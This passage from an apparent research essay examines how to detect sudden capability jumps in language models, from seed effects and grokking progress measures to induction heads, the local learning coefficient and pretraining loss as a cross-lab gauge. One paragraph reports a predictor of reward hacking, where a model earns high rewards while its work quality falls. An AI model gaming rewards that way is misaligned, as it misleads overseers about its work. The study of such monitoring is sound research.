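The addition models each trained in less than six hours on one chip, and seeds may matter less in larger models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* confirmed the effect in Pythia, a family of open language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Some of the models below 160 million parameters never learned to complete a repeated string, but all of those with 160 or 410 million did. However, most of the sharp rises in that study come from tests with a single prompt per task. The timing differed between prompts, so a benchmark that averages many prompts would show a more gradual rise.

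However, Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, examined 50 Pythia runs at these sizes and found that training was highly consistent across seeds, apart from a few outlier runs. This result is compatible with the earlier one if overall performance is stable while the timing of individual skills varies.

Seed effects may also shrink as models grow. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much the next-token predictions of models with different seeds disagreed. Larger models came back into agreement late in training, while smaller ones never did. But models can agree on average over ordinary text and still differ greatly on particular tasks. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied widely across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters,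 and still varied substantially when the order of the data was the same.

The largest model with evidence of sudden changes during training is OLMo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave its checkpoints simple sums after a series of worked examples whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on. The model could either work out the next sum or just continue the sequence. Accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, zero after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Scores on common benchmarks were stable throughout training. The researchers saw similar swings when they measured the difference in probability between the correct and incorrect answers, so the swings were not caused by scoring each answer as simply right or wrong.

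The model probably shifted between two ways of responding that it already had, rather than forgetting arithmetic and relearning it within 40 billion tokens. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow mechanisms compete for limited space in the network, and that recent training data affects which one dominates. Whichever explanation is right, a monitoring test at 2.19 trillion tokens would have missed an ability that returned soon afterwards. Wen and colleagues also found that larger models generalised more often but showed the same instability on harder tasks.

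These experiments make it plausible that frontier models acquire some abilities abruptly, but they don't show how many or which ones. The clearest cases involve elementary skills such as copying, arithmetic and grammar. Long practical tasks combine many skills, so performance on them could improve smoothly even if each skill arrives abruptly, or a model could succeed only once it has the last skill it needs. Most of this evidence also comes from pretraining, so it provides little information about jumps during reinforcement learning.

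### How to tell a real jump from an artefact

When a score rises suddenly, five checks can narrow down the cause. The cheapest come first.

1. Hold the prompts and elicitation fixed. Testers should rerun the older models with the same instructions, tools, number of attempts and marking rules as the new one. If the jump disappears, the testing procedure caused it. One prompt may suit the new model better, so it is safer to fix a set of several, including a cloze version of any multiple-choice test. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends removing the worked examples, because a model may be learning the task from them. All this is affordable at frontier scale if the developer has kept the older models.

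2. Rescore the outputs with a continuous metric. This rules out a pass mark as the cause. The metric has to compare correct answers with wrong ones, and testers need to know what guessing would score on it. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a stricter version, which is to fit a curve to the continuous scores from before the jump, predict where they will cross the pass mark, and compare the prediction with the observed jump. If the continuous score itself jumps, the pass mark is not a sufficient explanation. Rescoring costs little for anyone with access to the model's probabilities, but long tasks with many possible solutions may have no suitable metric.

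3. Enlarge the test. More questions show whether the earlier models were really at zero or at chance, and whether the rise is larger than the noise. This is cheap for arithmetic, where a program can generate and mark the questions. It is expensive for tasks that take an expert days to write or complete, and a developer may only be able to afford a few dozen of those.

4. Add intermediate checkpoints and model sizes. These rule out a gap in the data as the cause of the jump. Testing saved checkpoints is affordable, but they have to be close together. At Du's spacing of 43 billion tokens, a developer could have missed the whole collapse and recovery in OLMo3-32B. A checkpoint from the middle of a run is also not equivalent to a finished model, because training normally ends with progressively smaller adjustments to the weights. Du and colleagues trained their 28 smaller models from scratch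 for this reason. Filling gaps between frontier models in the same way would mean training more very large models, which is rarely affordable.

5. Repeat the training run with other seeds. Only this shows whether the jump is typical of models of that size or an accident of one run. A few repeats may not be enough. If half of all runs succeed, three runs will still agree with each other a quarter of the time.

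Developers can't realistically carry out the last check at frontier scale. Du's 32-billion-parameter model took 20 days on 2,048 chips, so ten runs would take nearly 10 million chip-hours, and frontier runs use far more. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) studied much smaller models, yet it used single runs for its main experiments and repeated only one setting, at 3 billion parameters, with three seeds. Replacing a few layers and retraining, as Zhao and colleagues did, takes less compute, but all the copies inherit most of what the original model learned. A developer who has completed the other four checks can say that a particular model changed abruptly, but not that the next model of the same size would do so at the same point.

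## Signs of change inside a model during training

All the checks described so far begin only after a score has risen. A developer who could observe changes inside the network might get an earlier warning, because a new mechanism can develop for some time before it affects the model's answers. During that time, the mechanism may lack a necessary part, or the model may still be getting its answers from an older mechanism. The clearest example comes from very small networks that learn a kind of arithmetic.

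### Grokking in modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind current language models, to do addition modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 makes 7. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others, which means it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs), its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

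By examining the finished network, Nanda and colleagues worked out how it adds. It turns each number into an angle, as a clock face does with hours, and adds the angles. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle w_k·a, where w_k = 2πk/113, and the network represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It combines the sines and cosines of the two inputs using standard trigonometric identities, then gives each possible answer c a score close to a weighted sum of

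cos(w_k(a + b − c))

over five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every one of these cosines reaches its maximum when c is correct. With a single frequency, the best wrong answer would come within 0.2% of the maximum. Using five separates the right answer more clearly, because a wrong answer that does well at one frequency will usually do worse at others.

Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could go back through the run and measure how much of it was in place at each point. They computed two such quantities, which they call progress measures. Both use a Fourier transform to rewrite the network's outputs for all 12,769 sums as a combination of waves. For the restricted loss, the researchers keep only a constant and the 20 waves that belong to the five key frequencies, then calculate the loss. It falls as the new algorithm gets better at solving the task on its own. For the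 excluded loss, they remove only the key frequencies and calculate the loss on the training sums. It rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm instead of memorised answers.

Until epoch 1,400, the network memorised answers, and the restricted loss stayed high. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss dropped only after epoch 9,400, when weight decay, a rule that steadily shrinks the weights, removed the memorised answers. The two progress measures, excluded and restricted loss, therefore began to change about 8,000 epochs before the test loss did.

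Nobody could have used this warning during the run, because Nanda and colleagues identified the five frequencies from the finished network. They also tracked how strongly the weights concentrated on a few frequencies, a measure that doesn't require knowing which frequencies matter. But it rose sharply only in the last phase, as test loss fell. They acknowledge that they could not predict when the jump would come.

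Grokking also depends on unusual conditions. These networks did not grok without weight decay or something similar, and the delay disappeared when they had enough training data. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that language model pretraining differs in dataset size, weight decay and the number of passes over the data. Nobody has shown that the quantitative results apply to language models.

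### An alarm that does not require the algorithm

Some researchers have looked for warnings of grokking that work without knowledge of what the network is learning. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) examined oscillations early in the loss curve. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, instead measures whether the order of training updates matters. Starting from the current weights, the program makes one update on a batch of examples A and then one on a batch B. It returns to the starting point and does the same in the opposite order. The commutator defect is the distance between the two results, adjusted for the size of the updates:

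D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖η g_A‖ · ‖η g_B‖),

where θ_AB and θ_BA are the weights after each order, g_A and g_B are the gradients (the directions in which the two batches push the weights), and η is the step size. The defect is large when the loss changes in a strongly curved way around the current weights. Each measurement costs about as much as four ordinary training steps.

Xu's alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both ten times its initial level and a fixed minimum. Xu tested it on small transformers that either translated commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions or tracked how deeply brackets were nested. The alarm came before the jump in accuracy in 25 or 26 of the 27 runs that grokked (the paper's counts differ).

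The alarm gives little information about when the jump will come. In three command-translation runs that differed only in their random seed, it went off after 1,000 to 1,500 steps, and the jumps followed 800, 2,500 and 14,500 steps later. Xu fits a formula to the command-translation runs,

lead time = 0.149 · t^1.18,

where t is the step at which the network groks. A monitor would need to know t to use it, and t is what the monitor is trying to predict. The formula also can't hold for long runs. Beyond about 39,000 steps it gives a lead time longer than the training that precedes the jump. In the slowest run, which grokked at step 115,000, it puts the alarm some 25,000 steps before training began.

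Xu reports no false positives in six control runs without weight decay, but this count appears to be based on none of the controls having grokked. A false-alarm rate would count how often the alarm went off in them. Xu also mentions that curvature grew by a factor of 30 to 50 in modular-arithmetic runs that did not grok, well above the tenfold threshold. A higher threshold might work, since *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) found the defect 10 to 1,000 times larger in grokking runs than in controls. But even if the alarm had not gone off in any of the six controls, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39%. The networks had at most 1.5 million parameters, and Xu has not tested the method on large language models.

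### Induction heads

In language models, the best-studied internal change during training is the formation of induction heads. An attention head is a component that lets the network use information from earlier tokens when it processes the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two heads that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a text has mentioned "Tamsin Okoro" and now reaches "Tamsin" again. A previous-token head in an early layer has attached to "Okoro" the information that "Tamsin" came before it. The induction head, in a later layer, uses that information to locate "Okoro" and raises its probability. The circuit works for any pair of tokens, so researchers can test for it with a repeated string of random tokens.

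To see what the circuit contributes, Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model benefits from more preceding text. Their in-context learning score is the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts, so a more negative score means a greater benefit. They tracked 34 transformers during training. In every model with more than one layer, the score improved sharply early in training, just as induction heads formed. Barez and colleagues place this change at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The training loss, which otherwise falls smoothly, has a small bump in the same period.

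The researchers also tested whether the circuit caused the improvement. They changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the work of both heads. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and the improvement came earlier in deeper models. Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence is mainly that induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves.

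A monitor can't rely on seeing such a bump for other abilities because, as Barez and colleagues point out, most internal changes are too small to show in the total loss. In this case, the bump also coincides with the new ability, so it gives no advance warning. Theory may eventually help predict when abilities will emerge. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time until an induction head emerges in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the input length. That prediction applies to one circuit whose structure they already knew.

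### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient measures how precisely a network's weights have to be set to keep the loss low. Researchers can calculate it for the whole network without knowing which circuit to look for. If many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged, the coefficient is low and the network's solution is, in this sense, simple. The coefficient rises when the network develops a structure that depends on more precise weights.

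The definition uses the volume V(ε) of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where λ is the local learning coefficient, c is a constant, and m is a second geometric quantity, equal to 1 in simple cases. Take a network with two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂². The settings with a loss of at most ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is only w₁², the second weight can take any value. The low-loss settings then form a strip of width 2√ε, and λ is ½.

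Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a real network. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, use the estimate

λ̂ = nβ · [average loss near w* − loss at w*],

where w* is a checkpoint's weights, n is the number of examples, and β controls how strongly the procedure favours low loss. To find the average, a program lets the weights wander randomly around the checkpoint. If they can wander without raising the loss much, the coefficient is low. Strictly, the coefficient is defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a checkpoint in the middle of training has not reached, but the researchers obtained stable estimates by keeping the weights close to their starting point.

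They applied this to a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and divided its training into five stages at the plateaus in the curve of λ̂. In the first stage, the model learned which tokens tend to follow each other, and in the second it learned longer common sequences. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth. The researchers did not identify a comparable change in the fifth. Training runs with other random seeds divided similarly.

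The match is persuasive because the researchers set the stage boundaries using the coefficient, not the circuits. However, they deliberately chose an architecture in which earlier work had found induction heads, so they knew what to look for. They also smoothed the curve before locating the plateaus, and a plateau can be recognised only after the curve has levelled off. Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition before it happens.

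### Word statistics in a small Shakespeare model

Other signals come from the text a model produces during training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* studied a 3.6-million-parameter model that learned to write one character at a time from about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare. The researchers trained it with five random seeds for 600 epochs and generated 30,000 characters at each checkpoint. They counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

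They report that several statistics changed together at epochs 230 to 250, although the loss curves were smooth. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The variety of incorrect words peaked near epoch 250 and then collapsed. They also divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and calculated the index of dispersion D, the variance of these counts divided by their mean. Counts of independent random events follow a Poisson distribution, for which D is 1. D started near 1 and ended below it for correct words, while for incorrect words it started below 1 and rose towards it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the whole distribution of counts is from a Poisson distribution, changed in the same period.

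The researchers treat these statistics as independent confirmation of a sudden reorganisation, but simple arithmetic links most of them. Suppose each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others. The number of correct words in a window then has mean 21q and variance 21q(1 − q), so

D = 1 − q.

For incorrect words, the same calculation gives D = q. As q rises, D falls from near 1 for correct words and rises towards 1 for incorrect words, as the study found. The divergence also changes, because such counts resemble a Poisson distribution only when the events are rare. A growing share of correct words could therefore produce all of these changes, but it would not explain why D for correct words briefly returned towards 1 during the transition.

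The way the program generated text may also have made the change look more abrupt. By default, it chose the most likely character at each step, so a small change in the model's probabilities could alter the text if it made a different character the most likely. The changes were less simultaneous than the summary suggests, since the variety of correct words grew fastest between epochs 250 and 400. Results from the five seeds make it likely that this model's vocabulary changed quickly at about this time. The evidence for a sudden change inside the network is weak, because the researchers did not measure its internals.

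### Larger models and reinforcement learning

The largest models in published tests of internal signals appear to have about 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues tracked models of up to 70 billion parameters, but they used the models' answers to prompts rather than internal signals.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tested whether previous-token heads give advance warning of induction. The researchers studied Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, then fixed their thresholds and predictions before examining two generations of OLMo, another open model family. In both generations, the previous-token head appeared before induction. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) found a longer lead in OLMo-2 7B. The model's internal representations of numbers, months and hours took on a regular geometry well before it could answer questions such as which month comes three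 months after March.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a case in which early steps toward a capability did not always lead to it. The task was to find the label for a particular class of example. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 learned to copy repeated labels, and later to withhold a label when none was repeated, but it never learned to find the right one. The 7-billion-parameter model learned all three. Treating the first two steps as a warning of the third would therefore have raised a false alarm for the smaller model.

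| Model | Internal or partial sign | Sign present by (billion tokens) | Ability present by (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1 | Previous-token head | 8 | 12 |
| OLMo-2 | Previous-token head | 1 | 21 |
| OLMo-2 7B | Geometry of numbers and months at half its final strength | 21 | 84 or 630 for half of the final ability, depending on the domain |
| OLMo-2 1B | Withholding a label | 839 | Never, in 4,000 |

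The gaps between checkpoints make these lead times imprecise. Induction in OLMo-2 could have appeared between 1 and 21 billion tokens. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports that two internal measures jumped together in Pythia-1.4B between steps 256 and 512, but these were neighbouring checkpoints, so the change may have been gradual. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) covers about 10 trillion tokens of training in OLMo-3 7B with 20 checkpoints, or about one every 500 billion tokens. At that spacing, a swing as brief as the one in OLMo3-32B would probably go unnoticed.

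A developer can test whether a checkpoint is ready for RL by briefly training it with RL. This can reveal a large change in what the model can learn, even when its score before RL is still low. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) did this with OLMo-2 7B on arithmetic word problems. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised accuracy by an average of only 0.4 percentage points. After 3.9 trillion tokens, the model still solved only 2.5% of the problems before RL, but RL raised its accuracy by an average of 79.5 points.

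*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) applied the local learning coefficient to reinforcement learning. In 25 models, trained with settings chosen to produce two transitions, the average estimate rose from 28 to 126 and then to 329. Individual models varied so much that an estimate of 200 would be about one and a half standard deviations from the averages of both later phases, and you couldn't tell from it which of those phases the model was in.

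A signal may also change sharply without any improvement in scores. *Internalize the Temperature* (2026) tracked entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens, while a language model trained on its own outputs in preparation for RL. Entropy rose slowly and then jumped, but accuracy on two benchmarks of mathematics and science stayed about the same. The researchers think the model had begun to explore new lines of reasoning. An entropy alarm would have detected a real change in behaviour, though neither benchmark showed a new ability.

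Barez and colleagues describe a predictor of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn high rewards while the quality of its work falls. The predictor uses measurements such as how far the model has drifted during training and how varied its outputs are. Its ROC-AUC is 0.82, which means it scores a random case that led to reward hacking above a random case that did not 82% of the time. The false-alarm rate depends on where the developer sets the threshold. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 80% of the cases that led to reward hacking will also flag about a third of those that did not.

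### Dating a known change and discovering an unknown one

In most of this work, researchers choose an ability or circuit they already understand, design a measure for it, and look back through saved checkpoints to see when it formed. But a developer worried about an ability nobody has anticipated needs a method that detects an unfamiliar change and helps identify it, preferably before the ability is usable.

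A few methods have found structures that nobody had specified in advance. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) calculated a version of the coefficient for each head in a two-layer model. The coefficient changed in similar ways during training for heads with similar functions, and according to Barez and colleagues, the analysis revealed a previously undocumented circuit for common sequences of tokens. They also describe POLCA, a method that groups examples whose losses change in similar ways during training to find concepts that no existing test was tracking. Both analyses identified what a model had already learned rather than predicting abilities it did not yet have.

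*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* is the main exception to the pattern of identifying signs in retrospect. The paper fixes its rules in advance and reports forecasts for individual runs, with bounds on false alarms. But it forecasts induction, which researchers had understood for years. Its test on the OLMo families also checked only whether the previous-token head came before induction. A test of false alarms would need models that form the previous-token head but never learn induction. One-layer models would suit this test because they have room for a previous-token head but normally can't form the full induction circuit.

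Other reported lead times have weaker support. *Feature Lottery?* (2026), a study of image networks, warns that its figures come from one seed per condition and from thresholds chosen after the results were known. In one experiment intended to disturb training, the signal preceded an improvement in the network. Such a signal may show that a model is changing without showing whether it is getting better or worse.

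Searching for unknown changes also increases the number of false alarms, because a monitor has to watch many signals. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tracked 16,384 internal features across checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models. If each feature had a one-in-a-thousand chance of crossing an alarm threshold through noise, every comparison between checkpoints would produce about 16 false alarms. A developer could respond to each alarm by running a wider set of ability tests on those checkpoints, provided the tests are automatic.

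## Pretraining loss as a common gauge of capability

A developer can monitor the capability of a whole base model through a single number, its pretraining loss, instead of watching thousands of internal features. In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that all frontier developers track this number. His post included the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, although competitors can use them to see how far the company has got. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI had tracked the measure privately since at least 2019.

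### From better prediction to new abilities

Pachocki argues that AI development techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from one process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Code shows why prediction might require ability. A weak model can predict closing brackets and repeated variable names, but predicting the line that fixes a bug requires some understanding of what the program is meant to do. Once a model predicts the easy tokens almost perfectly, it can lower its loss further only by improving on the hard ones, where that understanding helps most.

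If this is right, an observer can see that a model is gaining important abilities without listing them in advance. Loss also measures the results of research, whether people or AI systems did it, but a limit on training compute would miss a developer's progress in getting better models from the same chips. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes an employee of the AI evaluation organisation METR who prefers loss to compute for this reason.

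overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70. In terms of perplexity, the models went from choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens to choosing among 2.1, and the next abilities should appear near 2.0.

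Pachocki does not know what those abilities will be, and adds that developers may not be testing for them today. The expectation is an extrapolation from recent progress, not a prediction from a theory of what loss each skill requires. As the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked in a comment that thezvi quotes, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Du and colleagues found loss thresholds for a few benchmarks, but only by testing models on both sides of each threshold. The mathematical results are also hard to credit to pretraining alone, because post-training had improved a great deal in the meantime.

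### The break in February 2026

Cotra and Denain of METR found a sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's figures by fitting two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss falls by 0.022 a year on the first line and by 0.156 a year on the second. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary, gives METR's range as four to ten times.

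The first line averages one year of rapid decline with a long plateau. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives release dates of March 2022 for GPT-3.5 and March 2023 for GPT-4, so loss fell by about 0.08 in that year. It then barely changed. As thezvi points out, GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and had a similar loss. Since February 2026, loss has fallen seven times as fast as the first line's average, but only about twice as fast as it did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

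Under the usual scaling law, multiplying a model's size by the same factor every year shrinks the reducible part of the loss by the same percentage every year, so the loss falls by less each year. If the reducible part is 0.40 and shrinks by 10% a year, the loss falls by 0.040 in the first year and 0.036 in the second. To make the loss fall faster, a developer has to increase size faster than before or find better data, architectures or training methods.

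The plateau fits gw's explanation that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled and left a backlog of research. As evidence, gw cites OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud preceded GPT-6.2 by five or six months, by gw's estimate. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI could have fit in a few overlapping runs, each larger than the last.

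Alternatively, research may have sped up, perhaps because AI systems now do part of it. Pachocki's post says an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that AI would contribute to them. But this is a forecast, so it doesn't explain what happened in 2026.

It matters to a monitor which explanation is right. If the faster progress comes from a backlog of research, it will end when the backlog runs out, but if AI is accelerating the research, progress could continue at the new pace or a faster one. A developer would take less than five months to go from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 at the recent rate, but almost three years at the earlier one.

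OpenAI could settle part of this by publishing the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, as Raschka (2026) requests in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as their predecessors, larger training runs explain the fall in loss. If they lie below that curve, OpenAI has improved its data or methods. Knowing when researchers developed those improvements would then help show whether they came from a backlog, which would consist mostly of work from 2024 and 2025.

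### Could the shape be an artefact?

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts it but notes that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of held-out text. The noise this adds depends on the number of tokens. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2, the average over 10,000 independent tokens has a standard error of 0.02, and the average over a million has one of 0.002. Real tokens are not independent, so the true errors would be larger.

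An error of 0.02 would be as large as a whole year's progress on the first line, but far too small to explain the fall from roughly GPT-4's level to 0.76. All the models predicted the same text, so an unusually hard file would raise every score, and the effect would partly cancel out in comparisons. A small test set could therefore distort the plateau or move the break by some months, but it is unlikely to have created the fall.

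Changing the tokenizer also makes losses per token harder to compare. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer called cl100k, while GPT-4o used o200k, whose vocabulary is about twice as large. thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the switch. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer tokens, so each token covers more text and the loss per token rises. If o200k needed 3% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, a loss of 0.904 under o200k would equal 0.877 under cl100k.

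In that case, pretraining improved more between GPT-4 and GPT-4o than the curve shows, and the acceleration in 2026 was smaller. But the tokenizer switch happened in 2024, so it can't have caused a fall that began two years later. Only another tokenizer change around February 2026 could have caused it.

Ord also objects that the test text is code. Developers now put more code into their training data, so a model could improve on this test faster than on text in general. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence against this concern. Ivanov measured open-weight models' losses on collections of code, web text and miscellaneous data, all written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three collections correlated strongly, and the choice of collection made little difference to the results. OpenAI's models may differ, but the company could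 check by publishing their losses on ordinary prose.

The best evidence that the faster fall in OpenAI's loss is not an artefact comes from Anthropic. In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the loss curve of the company's models. According to Techkoll, METR reads the curve as suggesting that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. A quirk of OpenAI's test set would not affect Anthropic's curve. The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A smaller change at a company whose pretraining had not stalled also fits gw's explanation.

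### Why loss per token differs between companies

Anyone who puts the two curves on the same axes will be misled, even if both companies test the same text. Suppose that two models each assign a text a total loss of 200 nats, the unit for losses that use natural logarithms. They predict the text equally well. If one tokenizer splits the text into 250 tokens and the other into 320, the losses per token are

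200 / 250 = 0.80 and 200 / 320 = 0.625.

Under a limit of 0.70, only the second developer would have to stop. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that this is a real problem for OpenAI and Anthropic, because Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This lowers Anthropic's loss per token and would bring it to any fixed limit sooner. Several OpenAI staff replied that they were not making a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers is not hard.

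They are right about the arithmetic. A text has the same number of bytes whatever the tokenizer, so one can divide the total loss by the bytes instead:

bits per byte = (L · T) / (B · ln 2),

where L is the loss per token, T is the number of tokens, B is the number of bytes, and dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits. If the text above is 1,000 bytes long, both models score 0.29 bits per byte. This also has a direct meaning in terms of compression, since either model could be used to store the 1,000 bytes in about 36.

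This correction does not help if the companies test different texts, and OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own code. Code with a lot of boilerplate is easier to predict than code in which every line does something unusual, so the same model could have quite different scores in bits per byte on the two companies' code.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, reports Kaplan's advice to compare only the slopes of the two curves. But slopes depend on the tokenizer too. If both models in the example improve by 20 nats, loss falls by 0.08 per token for one and by 0.0625 for the other. Percentage changes avoid this problem, since both falls are 10%, but they still depend on how much of each company's code is predictable at all.

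A single shared text would solve this but create other difficulties. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) object to reporting one loss for a large test set that mixes many kinds of language. Their benchmark, *Paloma*, measures a model's fit to 546 domains separately. A model could improve on Python and get worse at legal prose while its average stayed the same, so developers would have to agree on how much weight to give each domain.

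Developers would also have to agree on how much preceding text the model sees, because tokens late in a long document are easier to predict than early ones. A developer that feeds in whole files will get a lower loss than one that feeds in short pieces. Finally, the text must stay out of everyone's training data. Once it is published, copies may end up in the next model's training set, and a model that has memorised the text will have a low loss without being more capable. An outside organisation could keep the text secret, but it would then need access to each developer's base models.

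### What loss misses after pretraining

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and notes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Unlike ordinary benchmarks, loss has no pass mark to create artificial jumps and no maximum score that all good models reach. Testers also don't need elicitation, since the model only has to assign probabilities to a text.

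Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning (RL). The table pairs OpenAI's pretraining losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both come from oaoage. Lorica gives the same scores for GPT-4o and o3, and The Rupture Brief gives the same figures for GPT-4o and o1. The last column gives Epoch AI's public scores as a check.

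| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (October 2024) | | 133 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.6 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four OpenAI models at predicting text, yet o1 and o3 scored higher on both indices. Noise is unlikely to explain o3's lead over GPT-4.5, because Epoch's intervals for the two models (144 to 149 and 131 to 139) do not overlap. The indices agree to within about two points on every model, but they are similar in design and could share the same faults.

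By a rough calculation, the fall in pretraining loss explains little of the gain in AECI from GPT-4o to o3. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, AECI rose by 10 points as loss fell by 0.028. At that rate, the fall of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3 would account for less than one of the 22 points between them. To gain all 22 points through better prediction alone, OpenAI would have needed a loss of about 0.84. This estimate treats a single pair of models as typical, but even at five times the rate, most of the gain would have come after pretraining.

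The reasoning models also gained from writing out long chains of reasoning before answering. The standard measure of loss tests one prediction at a time on a fixed text, and according to overfeed.news, Pachocki's post states that such reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. The gap in the table therefore includes both what the models learned during RL and the extra computation they use on each question.

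The break of February 2026 appears in OpenAI's loss but not in the ECI or in METR's own index. In a research note that Techkoll summarises, METR researchers suggest that this may be because benchmark scores depend both on how well a model predicts a token and on how effectively it uses many output tokens together. If OpenAI made most of its progress on using tokens together before 2026, and more of it on prediction afterwards, the scores could rise steadily throughout. Scoring the same models with a strict limit on answer length would test this, since the break should then be easier to see if the explanation is right.

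Pachocki's claim that surprising abilities come mainly from better compression does not fit the progress of 2024 and 2025 well. The large gains in mathematics and coding from GPT-4o to o3 came with almost no change in loss. A defender could reply that RL only brings out abilities that pretraining put there. Raschka takes a similar view: pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. The experiment in which RL helped a late checkpoint of OLMo-2 7B far more than an early one supports this view. If so, loss is a better guide to a model's potential than to its current abilities.

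### "Common limits"

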